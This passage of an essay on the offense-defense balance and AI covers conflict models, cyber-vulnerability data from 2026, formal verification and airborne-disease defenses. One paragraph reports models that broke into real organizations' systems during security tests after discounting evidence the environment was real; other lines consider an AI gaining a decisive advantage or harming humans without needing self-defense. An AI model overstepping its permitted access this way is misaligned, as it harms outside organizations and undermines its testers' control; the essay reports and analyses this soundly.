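The two sides may also have different tools. If the defender finds 99 percent of the flaws and the attacker only 50 percent, the attacker's chance of holding at least one usable flaw falls from 63 to 39 percent. If the attacker has the better tool instead, it holds about 50 usable flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the balance in computer security will depend partly on choices about who gets access to models, which research gets funded, and what standards apply. Defenders of critical systems are currently at a disadvantage because they have no standard way to check that an AI tool is reliable enough to use, whereas attackers can use any tool that works.

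The assumption that the two sides search independently may be too pessimistic about the defender's chances. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that highly optimized automated tools might find many of the same flaws. In the extreme case, both sides find the same 50 flaws, and the attacker has nothing to use. But their model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the search. They expect defenders to have a clear advantage only if defenders can find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

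### When defenders cannot cover everything

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce OD-scaling:

- **Local defense superiority.** An attack along any one route almost always fails if the defender has covered that route as fully as possible.
- **Defensive saturation.** With enough investment, the defender can cover every route fully.
- **Gap exploitation.** At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find at least one route that the defender has covered much less well.
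- **Aggregative success.** The attack as a whole fails if it fails along every route, and achieves something if it succeeds along any of them.

They doubt that missile defense meets the second condition. In a simple model of an attack on a warship, the attacker fires *A* missiles and the defender fires *D* interceptors, divided evenly among the missiles. If each interceptor has a probability *P* of destroying its target, and each surviving missile has a probability *Q* of hitting the ship, the expected number of hits is *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*). If *P* is 80 percent, every surviving missile hits, and the two sides fire equal numbers, then ten missiles produce two hits and a hundred produce twenty. To stop the number of hits from growing, the ship would have to surround itself with a wall of interceptors, but so many would get in one another's way. Increasing both missiles and interceptors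 therefore keeps helping the attacker.

Defensive drones might be able to form such a wall because they can hover, coordinate their movements, and destroy several attackers one after another. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider OD-scaling plausible but far from certain for drone swarms. Even if it occurred, larger swarms would at first make attacks easier.

Saturation may also be impossible if there are always new routes to cover. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models defenders who repeatedly find and repair weaknesses in an AI system. If the number of possible attacks is fixed, the defenders eventually block all of them, provided they always have some chance of finding each remaining weakness, their repairs work, and later updates don't undo those repairs. If the number grows without limit, they can eventually block any particular attack,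 but some other attack will always work.

AI could contribute to this growth. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models how fast new software flaws appear, which AI can accelerate, and how fast attackers exploit them and defenders fix them. In the model, successful attacks increase disproportionately when only attackers use AI.

Defenders with more to protect may be able to compensate by sharing information. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono 2026) models a defender that divides its effort among many possible points of attack. In the worst case, protection at each point falls toward zero as the number of points grows. But if a warning at one point fully carries over to detection at all the others, the number of points no longer matters. Bono thinks organizations will share too little because everyone benefits from the information, including those who contribute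 none. An institution that collected such warnings could improve everyone's defenses without being able to overpower anyone.

The same model accounts for attackers studying the defenses they face, which Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple models omit. The more a bank relies on an AI to detect intruders, the more an intruder gains by learning to fool that AI. Spending on defense can therefore give attackers more reason to invest, at least up to a point.

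### The argument from history

*The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) finds little sign that past technological revolutions moved the balance very far, although they also changed what attackers and defenders could do. The price of computing power fell by a factor of about ten million after the 1970s, yet viruses and ransomware did not endanger a large share of the online economy. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell by a factor of about a million without a noticeable increase in biological attacks. Wars killed about the same share of the world's people in 1640 as in 1940, and the death rate from war shows almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, although it varies enormously from year to year.

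Tabarrok tentatively explains this stability by pointing out that attackers have to defend themselves too. An invader has to hold the land it captures, and hackers need secure computers of their own. If everyone needs both offense and defense, a technology that favors one of them may do little to change who is powerful.

Tabarrok later added that people adapt to new weapons. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to kill an American president, but assassinations did not rise steadily, because the Secret Service put presidents behind armor and bulletproof glass. Similarly, if $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than losing its carriers. He concludes that forecasts that hold defenses constant give only an upper limit on the harm a new weapon will do.

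This is a good reason to distrust forecasts in which only the attackers improve. But adaptation takes time, and it often follows a successful attack. President Kennedy was riding in an open car when a rifleman killed him in 1963. The Secret Service could learn from that failure, but an attack that killed everyone would leave nobody to adapt. The upper limit is also little comfort if civilization is at stake and no countermeasure exists at any price.

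Encryption is a counterexample to the claim of stability. In the Second World War, governments had teams of brilliant people working to break one another's codes, and sometimes they succeeded. Today anyone can download encryption software that probably no government can break, although spies can still steal a password or trick someone into revealing it. One commenter on Tabarrok's essay noted that online commerce depends on public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. Many people assumed this was impossible until researchers invented it in the 1970s. If it had been impossible, companies would have put much less of value online, and a study of that smaller internet could still have found that attacks endangered only a small part of it. The amount of damage can therefore stay the same while the balance changes a great deal, because people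 avoid exposing what they can't protect.

*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (O'Keefe 2024) raises a similar problem with using war deaths as a measure. Strong defenses can make a war longer and deadlier, as in the First World War, so a steady death rate is weak evidence about whether attack or defense had the advantage. O'Keefe suggests looking at how much territory the strongest groups control instead. Four states now control about 30 percent of the world's land, far more than the four strongest groups could have controlled 100,000 years ago.

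O'Keefe also thinks the long-run trend matters less than whether an attacker can have a decisive advantage for a short time. Stronger neighbors have destroyed or permanently subjugated many societies, and those societies gained nothing if their conquerors later had to defend themselves. An AI might not even need to defend itself later. If it made the air unbreathable, humans would have to live in sealed buildings, while an AI that no longer depended on human labor might be hardly affected. The incentive Tabarrok relies on, the attacker's need to protect itself from its own kind of weapon, would then disappear.

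The deadliest wars have also become deadlier. According to O'Keefe, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 0.1 percent of the world's people, but several have since. One reader replied that this may be because wars have spread across more of the planet. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the people in Britain but hardly affected the global figure. Even so, when wars happen across the world at the same time, fewer places are left untouched. O'Keefe does not think the trend shows that a war is likely to cause human extinction, since the worst past conflicts killed only around 1 percent of humanity.

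### A better weapon and a head start

Historical examples of "offensive technology" often involve one side learning to use a weapon before the other. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, argues that this changes the balance of power and should not count as a change in the offense-defense balance. German tanks were devastating in 1940, when few foreign commanders understood how to use tanks. By the 1970s and 1980s, NATO and the Warsaw Pact both had large tank armies, and analysts generally believed that the defender would have the advantage in a conventional war between them. The tank may not have favored offense once everyone knew how to use it.

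The distinction matters for a guardian because most of the theory assumes that both sides have similar technology. An AI that alone discovered a new weapon could win even if the weapon would favor defenders once it spread, so OD-scaling does not rule out a decisive strategic advantage.

Fearon also tested the belief that offensive advantages cause wars, and found mixed support. Neighboring states fight much more often than distant ones, and the major powers have avoided war with one another since they acquired nuclear weapons, weapons he counts as favoring defense. But European wars were frequent between 1648 and 1789, even though they tended to be long contests of attrition, a sign that defense was strong. Wars between 1815 and 1914 were shorter and more decisive, but less frequent.

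He suggests that a strong offense can discourage leaders from fighting because it makes total defeat more likely. When defense is strong, a king can fight over a border province without much danger to his throne. After Napoleon, wars more often put the whole regime at risk. That risk could restrain governments even in an offense-dominant world, though not terrorists.

### Why there is no single balance

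In 2026 the blog The Course Correct began a series on misconceptions about the offense-defense balance, starting with the idea that there is only one such balance. In its example, the imaginary Countryland would have to spend three times as much as mountainous Nationplace to seize half of Nationplace's territory, so the balance for this attack is 3:1 in favor of defense. But Nationplace has too few people to guard all its land, so the balance for conquering the whole country is only 1:1. Better defenses against the smaller attack might lead Countryland to attempt the larger one instead.

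The balance also depends on who attacks. Countryland lies on an open plain, and defending half of it costs six times as much as attacking it, a balance of 1:6. Multiplying this by Nationplace's balance of 3:1 gives 1:2, so overall both countries do relatively better by attacking. Countryland is bad at attacking Nationplace but even worse at defending itself, so it has a reason to strike first.

Suppose Countryland builds enormous walls along its borders. Defending half the country now costs no more than attacking it, and the combined balance with Nationplace improves to 3:1. But the third country, Stateground, has a secret stockpile of contagious biological weapons. It has never used them against Countryland because it fears the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls make this less likely, so they remove Stateground's main reason for holding back.

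The blog uses the example to criticize a "naive" form of defensive acceleration that relies almost entirely on invention. It suggests that Countryland could ally itself with Stateground, spend more on biological defenses, or let enough people cross the border that an attacker would still fear infection. The attacker's own defenses could also create the danger, because a state whose people all had excellent air filters and vaccines would have less to fear from a pathogen it released abroad. This is a reason to share biological defenses widely, including with rivals.

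There is no agreed way to combine several balances into one. The blog gives one possible method, using an imagined balance of 1:50 between Countryland and Stateground and the 3:1 balance between Countryland and Nationplace. It averages them by taking the square root of their product, which gives about 1:4. Averaging ignores how an advantage in one kind of fighting can carry over to another. A 2021 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, gives the example of jamming an enemy's air defenses, which can clear the way for a much more destructive air attack.

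Research on AI has reached similar conclusions. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the same AI system can favor attackers in one use and defenders in another, depending on factors like how its developers release it and what safeguards it has. There may be no single answer even for computer security. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 expected effects of AI on cyber conflict, some of which help attackers and others defenders.

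### The dangerous middle

In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe explain why the welfare of states in their model falls and then rises as attack becomes easier, so that a moderate advantage for attackers is worse than a large one. When defense has a large advantage, a small army can keep the peace. As attack becomes easier, each state needs a larger army to deter the other, which leaves less money for improving people's lives. Eventually deterrence fails. If attack and defense are about equally effective at that point, the size of an army matters most, so both states arm heavily and fight a long war.

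When attack has a very large advantage, striking first matters more than having a bigger army, and wars end quickly. The model divides a war into operations, and an operation that ends in stalemate leads to another. If attack has an advantage of *m* to 1, each operation has a 1/(*m* + 1) chance of stalemate, and the expected number of operations is (*m* + 1)/*m*. A war takes 11 operations on average when defense has a 10:1 advantage, two when the sides are even, and 1.1 when attack has a 10:1 advantage.

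Napoleon found it much easier to invade central Europe, where good roads and short distances favored attack, than Russia. He invaded Prussia in 1806 with 160,000 men and took Berlin in 19 days. For Russia, he spent months assembling 685,000 men, most of whom died, deserted or became prisoners.

In the model, states recover some of their welfare because one conquers the other and no longer needs an army. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe point to Japan, where new siege cannons and professional armies helped a few warlords end more than a century of civil war and unify the country by 1600. This is the closest that general theory comes to a case for a dominant power. But the result holds only if war does little enough damage for victory to be worth having. A war with nuclear weapons or engineered diseases might do too much damage even if it lasted only a day. The model also leaves out how the winner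 will govern the people it has conquered, which is the main concern about a singleton created by force.

The three political scientists themselves urge caution. Uniting by agreement is better than uniting by conquest, although states often can't trust one another enough to agree. Leaders have also frequently overestimated the power of attack. Germany expected a quick victory over the Soviet Union in 1941, as North Korea did over the South in 1950. An AI could likewise overestimate offense and advise its government to strike first.

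### What general theory can predict about AI

Garfinkel and Dafoe identify three ways in which technology can change the offense-defense balance. It can create a new form of conflict, as computers did. It can change how an existing form works, as machine guns and barbed wire did in the First World War. Or it can increase the amount each side brings to the conflict, for example by making drones cheap enough to deploy in the millions. OD-scaling describes only the last of these. AI will almost certainly have that effect, because copying software costs very little, but it could also help someone invent a weapon for which nobody yet knows the contest success function.

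The theory is most informative about conflicts with a limited number of weak points that defenders can fix permanently. In those cases, better tools on both sides should eventually favor defense, and a guardian could protect people without being stronger than everyone else. The theory offers no such general reassurance where saturation is impossible or a single successful attack is fatal. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, along with attacks that trick people into giving up their passwords. These are two of the most important cases in the dispute about AI, and it isn't obvious that either has a limited number of weak points.

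Even where OD-scaling applies, it does not predict timing. In the example of the 100 flaws, defenders would be very vulnerable while both sides improved from finding 10 percent of the flaws to finding 99 percent, which could take six months or thirty years. A short transition would leave fewer opportunities for attack but also less time to install repairs. If the danger is greatest during this transition, humanity might need unusually strong protection for a limited time, such as restricted access to the best flaw-finding tools until defenders had used them. Defenders would have to get the tools first, but this is a much weaker requirement than permanent dominance.

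## Evidence from computer security

Computer security is an early test of OD-scaling because AI has already changed the work of both hackers and defenders. In 2026, AI found flaws much faster than people could fix them.

### What researchers expected

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University collects nine arguments that computer conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, and asks how better AI would affect each one. He also considers 48 statements about cyber conflict that Jervis helped compile.

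Some of the changes Lohn expected would help attackers. An attacker who needs only one success could use AI to make many more attempts, and terrorists could gain skills they now lack. Other changes would help defenders, who can run large AI models on their own computers. An intruder's AI has to either run on whatever computing power it can use unnoticed on the victim's machines or exchange data with a distant server, which may expose it. Defenders can also refuse to put a system online. Internet voting, for example, would be convenient but hard to protect.

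AI also changes what defenders have to protect. Lohn expected it to produce much more code, some of it containing AI components that attackers can trick. If a few AI systems wrote most of the world's software, the same mistake could appear in products from many companies, though developers might avoid this by telling the AI to vary its methods.

Lohn's prediction about repairs has held up especially well. He expected AI to find flaws and write patches faster, but pointed out that installing a patch often takes much longer than writing it. An update can interrupt a service or break other programs, so administrators want to test it first. He thought AI could help defenders more by speeding up these tests than by writing patches.

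The latest *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments were using AI in real attacks, but described it as uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more. It was published in February, before most of the year's surge in newly found security flaws.

### Many more known flaws

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on November 13, 2026, the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 software flaws recorded since the start of the year. Another tracker counted 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to searches with AI.

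These figures count entries in a public catalog where researchers and software makers record flaws. An entry often means that someone who wanted the flaw repaired has found it, so the increase does not show that software is getting worse. The increase also somewhat overstates the effect of AI, because part of it came from a change that let more organizations issue entries, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a tool for exploring the catalog, dates each flaw by its publication, which may come long after its discovery.

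Still, AI has become much better at finding flaws. On CyberGym, an academic test, AI models found under 20 percent of the flaws at the beginning of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

Attackers use a small share of the flaws that people find. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* by Garrity (2026), who works there. That was 1.4 percent of the number of flaws published in the same months, down from 2.7 percent in late 2023. In November, VulnCheck still put the share at about 1.4 percent.

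This is good news for defenders, but less so than it may seem. Some of the 495 flaws were older, and attackers may exploit this year's flaws later, so the percentage is not the chance that attackers will exploit a new flaw. And if the share stays the same while the total grows, the number of exploited flaws grows too. For example, 1.4 percent of 48,000 is about 670, while 1.4 percent of 100,000 is 1,400.

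Other counts also show that exploitation has grown more slowly than discovery. Cisco Talos, a security group, found that published flaws rose 105 percent in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37 percent (reported in Hinton 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Flaws found by AI also do not seem unusually dangerous. Garrity identified 1,061 of them and found that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for flaws in general.

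Large software makers are repairing flaws much faster than before. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws by Talos's count, compared with an average of about 100 a month before June, and attackers had already exploited only one of them. Mozilla used an Anthropic model to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier model had found two versions before, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. These figures favor defense, provided people install the updates.

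### Finding, fixing and installing

Many important programs depend on a few volunteers who have much less time than Microsoft's engineers. These programs are often open source, which means that anyone can read and reuse their code. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the flaws its models have found in such software. On November 2, they were as follows:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
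| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Findings that developers received | 5,087 |
| Reports that developers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that developers patched | 629 |

Developers had patched only about one in eight of the findings they received. Anthropic's public ledger shows even fewer repairs. It listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to developers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Many details in the ledger stay secret until a deadline passes, which may explain the difference.

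In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review of the project, Garrity calculated that Anthropic added 11,813 findings between September 8 and November 2 but marked only 15 more as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger omits repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. The ledger is therefore good evidence of a backlog in open-source software, but not of how quickly the whole industry repairs flaws.

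Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. The increase in duplicate entries from 2 to 1,670 therefore doesn't measure how often independent searchers find the same flaw. Garrity mistakenly took it as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first, which would be good news for defenders.

Anthropic attributes delays in its reporting to human checking. Sending developers unchecked findings shifts that checking to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports and had analyzed 34 by early November. He found that 19 did not describe security flaws and six described minor ones.

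For programs like curl, the main obstacle is now the human work of confirming and repairing flaws, while for products with large engineering teams it is more often getting patches installed. *Infosecurity Magazine* reported in October that Moody's, the credit rating agency, had found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

Suppose finding a flaw takes 10 days, writing the patch takes 20, and getting most users to install it takes 90. If AI made the first two steps instantaneous, the total would fall only from 120 days to 90. Publishing a patch can also make the wait more dangerous, because it helps attackers work out what the flaw was. Google's researchers found that attackers are getting better at using AI to study patches, and they attributed the rise in exploitation more to fast attacks on known flaws than to a surge in zero-days (Greig, 2026).

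Attackers sometimes start exploiting software flaws within a day of their publication. On November 8, VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, free software for managing medical records that serves an estimated 200 million patients. VulnCheck then set up decoy servers running vulnerable versions, as Baines (2026) describes in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*. The first attacks came on November 9, and the decoys recorded more than 1,000 over the next 23 days.

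Slow patching was a problem before today's AI. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt British hospitals that had not installed the patch.

### More attacks, mostly of familiar kinds

On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to the news site CyberScoop. This was a general assessment, not a count. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. So attackers are gaining for now, but largely because many defenders do not use the protection they already have.

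The figures from Japan are more alarming. According to Nippon.com, the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is at least seven times the spring rate. The figures do not measure how much harm each breach caused or show how many of the intruders used AI, although many observers suspect AI contributed.

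Garrity's data for the first half of the year show a smaller change. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence that attackers had exploited it fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. But attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, roughly as many as in the two previous years. Either attacks increased sharply after June, or many of the new attacks reused old flaws and stolen passwords, which Garrity's data would not include.

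AI systems have also attacked outsiders without anyone intending it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given them internet access. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

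### Proving that a program is correct

If developers could prove that a program was secure before releasing it, they would not have to find and patch its flaws afterwards. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every possible input. Ordinary testing cannot provide such a proof because there are too many inputs to try. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and a computer trying a billion per second would need around 10^22 years to test them all.

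Engineers write a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. They then prove that every possible run of the program satisfies it, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

For example, a bank's specification might require that a transfer never change the total amount of money and never leave an account below zero. Suppose one account holds *a* dollars and another holds *b*. The program subtracts *x* from the first and adds *x* to the second, but only if neither balance would fall below zero. The total stays the same because (*a* − *x*) + (*b* + *x*) = *a* + *b* for all values of *a*, *b* and *x*, so the program meets the specification. The proof is valid, but the bank forgot to require the other account holder's consent, so a customer can take $100 from someone else's account by transferring minus $100.

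Security proofs for real systems have had similar gaps. Researchers had proved important security properties of the procedure that Wi-Fi devices use to agree on encryption keys. But the proofs did not cover when a device should start using a key, and in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that attackers could exploit this gap to break the encryption.

Verification has also taken a lot of work. In 2009, the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, announced a proof covering about 8,700 lines of code. The proof was roughly 200,000 lines long, and the project took about 20 person-years. Whole operating systems can have tens of millions of lines of code. AI should make verification much less laborious, since AI systems can now write long proofs that computers can check.

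People could even accept a verified program from an AI they did not trust. If the checker worked, it would reject any false step in the proof, so the AI could not pass off a program that violated the specification. This partly answers Demski's worry about relying on misaligned AIs to build defenses against themselves. People would still have to make sure that the specification contained the right requirements and that the hardware behaved as assumed in the proof.

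### Whether defenders win in the end

Buterin expects tools for finding flaws and verifying code to become so good that developers catch every flaw before release. He admits that a superintelligent flaw-finder would give attackers a large advantage if defenders didn't have one, so his argument requires both sides to have the same tools. He also relies on sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in it cannot easily affect the rest of the computer.

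Catching flaws before release would help far more than faster patching. The average number of unpatched flaws is the number released each year multiplied by the average time, in years, that each takes to patch. If developers release 1,000 flaws a year and each takes three months to patch, about 250 are unpatched at any time. Patching each in three days reduces this to about eight. But if developers catch 99.9 percent of these flaws before release, only one a year gets through, and usually none is unpatched even if patching still takes three months.

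As evidence, Buterin cites a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code. The trend comes from a survey by an AI research tool and assumes that developers use the best security techniques, so it is weak evidence about ordinary software. He has a better argument against *AI 2027*. He reasons that if 100 million superintelligent AIs could not write secure code for critical systems, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario assumes.

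Buterin expects some flaws to remain because developers will sometimes misunderstand what people want and will continue to spend less effort on software that isn't critical for security. He thinks neither problem will let attackers take control of the systems that keep people alive. But misunderstandings may matter there too. Some of the OpenEMR flaws involved improper access control, meaning the program let people see or do things they should not. A hospital has to decide who may open a patient's file in an emergency, because the right rule can't be derived by proof.

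The argument also does not cover attacks on people, such as tricking an employee into approving a payment. It does not fully cover AI components either, because nobody can write an exact specification of when an AI assistant should trust an email. Formal verification could still limit the damage, for example by guaranteeing that the assistant cannot send more than $500 without a second person's approval.

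Buterin also wants manufacturers to design critical chips so that buyers can inspect them and confirm that nobody has altered them. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic about computer security than most leading experts.

Even if secure replacements existed tomorrow, old systems would remain in use for years. If factory controllers last 20 years, are evenly spread in age, and are replaced only when they wear out, three quarters of the old ones will still be running five years after a secure model goes on sale. Software can change faster, but not immediately. As Google moved new Android code to programming languages that prevent a common kind of memory error, the share of Android's security flaws caused by such errors fell from 76 percent in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. AI could rewrite old programs much more quickly, but someone would still have to test the new versions and sometimes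 shut down a power plant or hospital system to install them.

Buterin's claim is therefore more convincing for a limited set of critical systems whose owners are willing to pay for replacements than for the internet as a whole, where an attacker can choose among billions of neglected devices.

### The transition

Hinton reports that Talos expects the surge of newly found flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. Such a leveling off would fit OD-scaling, provided AI did not add new flaws as fast as it helped remove old ones.

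The prospect of better defenses could make attacks more likely. Lohn warns that attackers may use a flaw sooner if they expect defenders to find it. Suppose a government has secret access to a rival's power grid and is saving it for a possible war. If the government learns the rival is about to replace the grid's software, it may use the access during a crisis before losing it.

Garrity thinks giving defenders access to more advanced models is currently more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. But access would accomplish little without people to check the findings, money for volunteer developers, and authority to take vulnerable infrastructure offline, none of which requires a dominant AI.

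The timing of AI progress is the main uncertainty. If securing the world's critical systems takes ten years but AI becomes able to disable them in two, defenders' eventual advantage will come too late. A guardian would then have to protect computers it knew were insecure, by restricting attackers' access to powerful AI or by disconnecting the most important machines.

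## Evidence from biological, nuclear and drone attack

Most writers on the dangers of AI expect attackers to have a larger advantage in biology than in computing, because programmers can find and repair flaws in software more easily than anyone can fix weaknesses in the human body.

### Why biology seems to favor attackers

A pathogen copies itself, so a small release can grow into a pandemic with no further effort from the attacker. Defenders have to notice the disease, design a vaccine or drug, make enough of it, and deliver it to billions of people. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that countermeasures will therefore lag behind new threats, and add that many viruses still have no cure. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls biology the area that worries him most. He expects much of the damage to happen before defenders respond, unless they respond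 extremely fast. He is more hopeful about computer security, where he thinks defense might keep up if people invest in it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the effect of AI on biological risk as very uncertain. In one study, an OpenAI model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virus-laboratory procedures. But attackers also need equipment, controlled materials and practical skill. Early experiments, most of them small, found that AI gave people little or no help with harmless tasks that resemble parts of weapons work. A later experiment found that models without safeguards helped substantially. Amodei says that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas.

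Today, the few people who could make a pandemic pathogen are mostly scientists with careers to lose. Amodei fears that AI will give their skills to people who want to kill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had that motive, and its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 or 14 people, but nerve gas does not spread from person to person.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the researcher David Manheim, who points out that most people don't want to commit terrorism. Amodei takes seriously a related objection, that would-be killers may find disease unappealing because it takes months of patient work, is hard to aim, and could infect them too. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he thinks the risk becomes serious when millions of people have the means for several years.

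As far as anyone knows, nobody has ever started a pandemic on purpose. The case for an attacker's advantage therefore depends on reasoning about pathogens and vaccines, not on a record of such attacks. It also applies mainly to defenses that begin after a release, and less to those already running, such as air filters.

### Cleaner air

High-efficiency (HEPA) filters trap the tiny particles that carry viruses. Far-ultraviolet light (far-UVC) damages microbes but hardly penetrates human skin or eyes, so lamps can stay on while people are in the room. Both work well in laboratories. Hiwar, Adamson and Brenner (2025), in *Experimental analysis to quantify inactivation of microorganisms by Far-UVC irradiation*, found that far-UVC lamps cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by about 95 percent.

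Results in occupied buildings have been much weaker. In *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 91 English care homes to receive portable filters or continue as usual. Residents had 0.99 respiratory infections per winter in homes with filters and 1.04 in the others. After adjustment, the infection rate was 8 percent lower with filters, but the margin of error ranged from 36 percent fewer infections to 33 percent more.

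Critics think the study did not test the filters fairly. In CIDRAP News' *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, two air-quality scientists said the devices probably cleaned the air in each room only once or twice an hour, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends five times. The researchers had asked staff to use quiet settings because they expected residents to tolerate them better, according to *Lessons learned from using high efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filtration units*. One resident kept switching off the filter nearest him to save electricity.

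The trial therefore shows little about what powerful filters could do, but it is quite good evidence of what happens when busy institutions have to maintain the filters they are given.

Ultraviolet light has a similar record. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of an older kind of ultraviolet device in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of four Australian care homes. Infections were 9 percent lower while the devices were on, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. An analysis the researchers added later found a clearer reduction of 12 percent. Residents' bedrooms had no devices, and the trial could reliably detect only a much larger effect.

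*The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most dramatic result, from a comparison of ten ordinary Danish care homes with two that had far-UVC lamps. The home with lamps only in its common rooms had 88 percent fewer infections that needed hospital treatment, while the home that also had lamps in residents' rooms had only 31 percent fewer, with a very wide margin of error. More light should not produce a smaller benefit, so other differences between the homes probably explain part of the result, as Kristensen and colleagues acknowledge. They did not assign the homes at random, and one of the researchers is affiliated with the lamps' manufacturer.

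*Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a French trial that should provide better evidence. The 12 nursing homes in the trial have a total of 848 devices. Some contain a hidden filter that blocks the ultraviolet light, so nobody in the homes can tell which devices work. The last test period ended in April 2026.

Cost and safety also affect how quickly these technologies could spread. In 2023, 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities' *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* estimated that upgrading the air in all US commercial buildings would cost roughly $214 billion, though its researchers later replaced this early estimate. Germicidal lamps can also produce indoor pollutants, and *The Impact of UVC Light on Indoor Air Chemistry* (2025) recommends weighing that harm against the infections they prevent. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*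 (2025) announced Blueprint Biosecurity's plan for far-UVC, published in March 2025. The remaining work then included measuring safe and effective doses and then running large randomized trials.

### Buterin's eighteenfold reduction

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by its basic reproduction number, *R*₀, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. If defenses push the actual number below 1, each generation of cases is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out.

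Buterin suggests that better air quality could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate testing and quarantine by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, which he rounds to "perhaps 10-20x". He says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

Buterin's claim about measles is true only near the top of his range. Measles has an *R*₀ of about 12 to 18. An eighteenfold reduction would lower that to between 0.67 and 1, so the disease would die out or, at worst, hold steady. But a tenfold reduction would leave it at 1.2 to 1.8, and measles would still spread. The original strain of Covid, with an *R*₀ of roughly 2.5 to 3, would die out even at the bottom of Buterin's range.

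The estimate also assumes that everybody has the defenses. If all three measures apply to a share *c* of transmission and none applies to the rest, the number of new cases per case becomes *R*₀ × (1 − *c* + *c*/18).

| Share of transmission covered | Overall reduction | New cases per case, *R*₀ = 15 | New cases per case, *R*₀ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times | 7.9 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 4.1 times | 3.7 | 0.6 |
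| 90% | 6.7 times | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 99% | 15 times | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 18 times | 0.8 | 0.1 |

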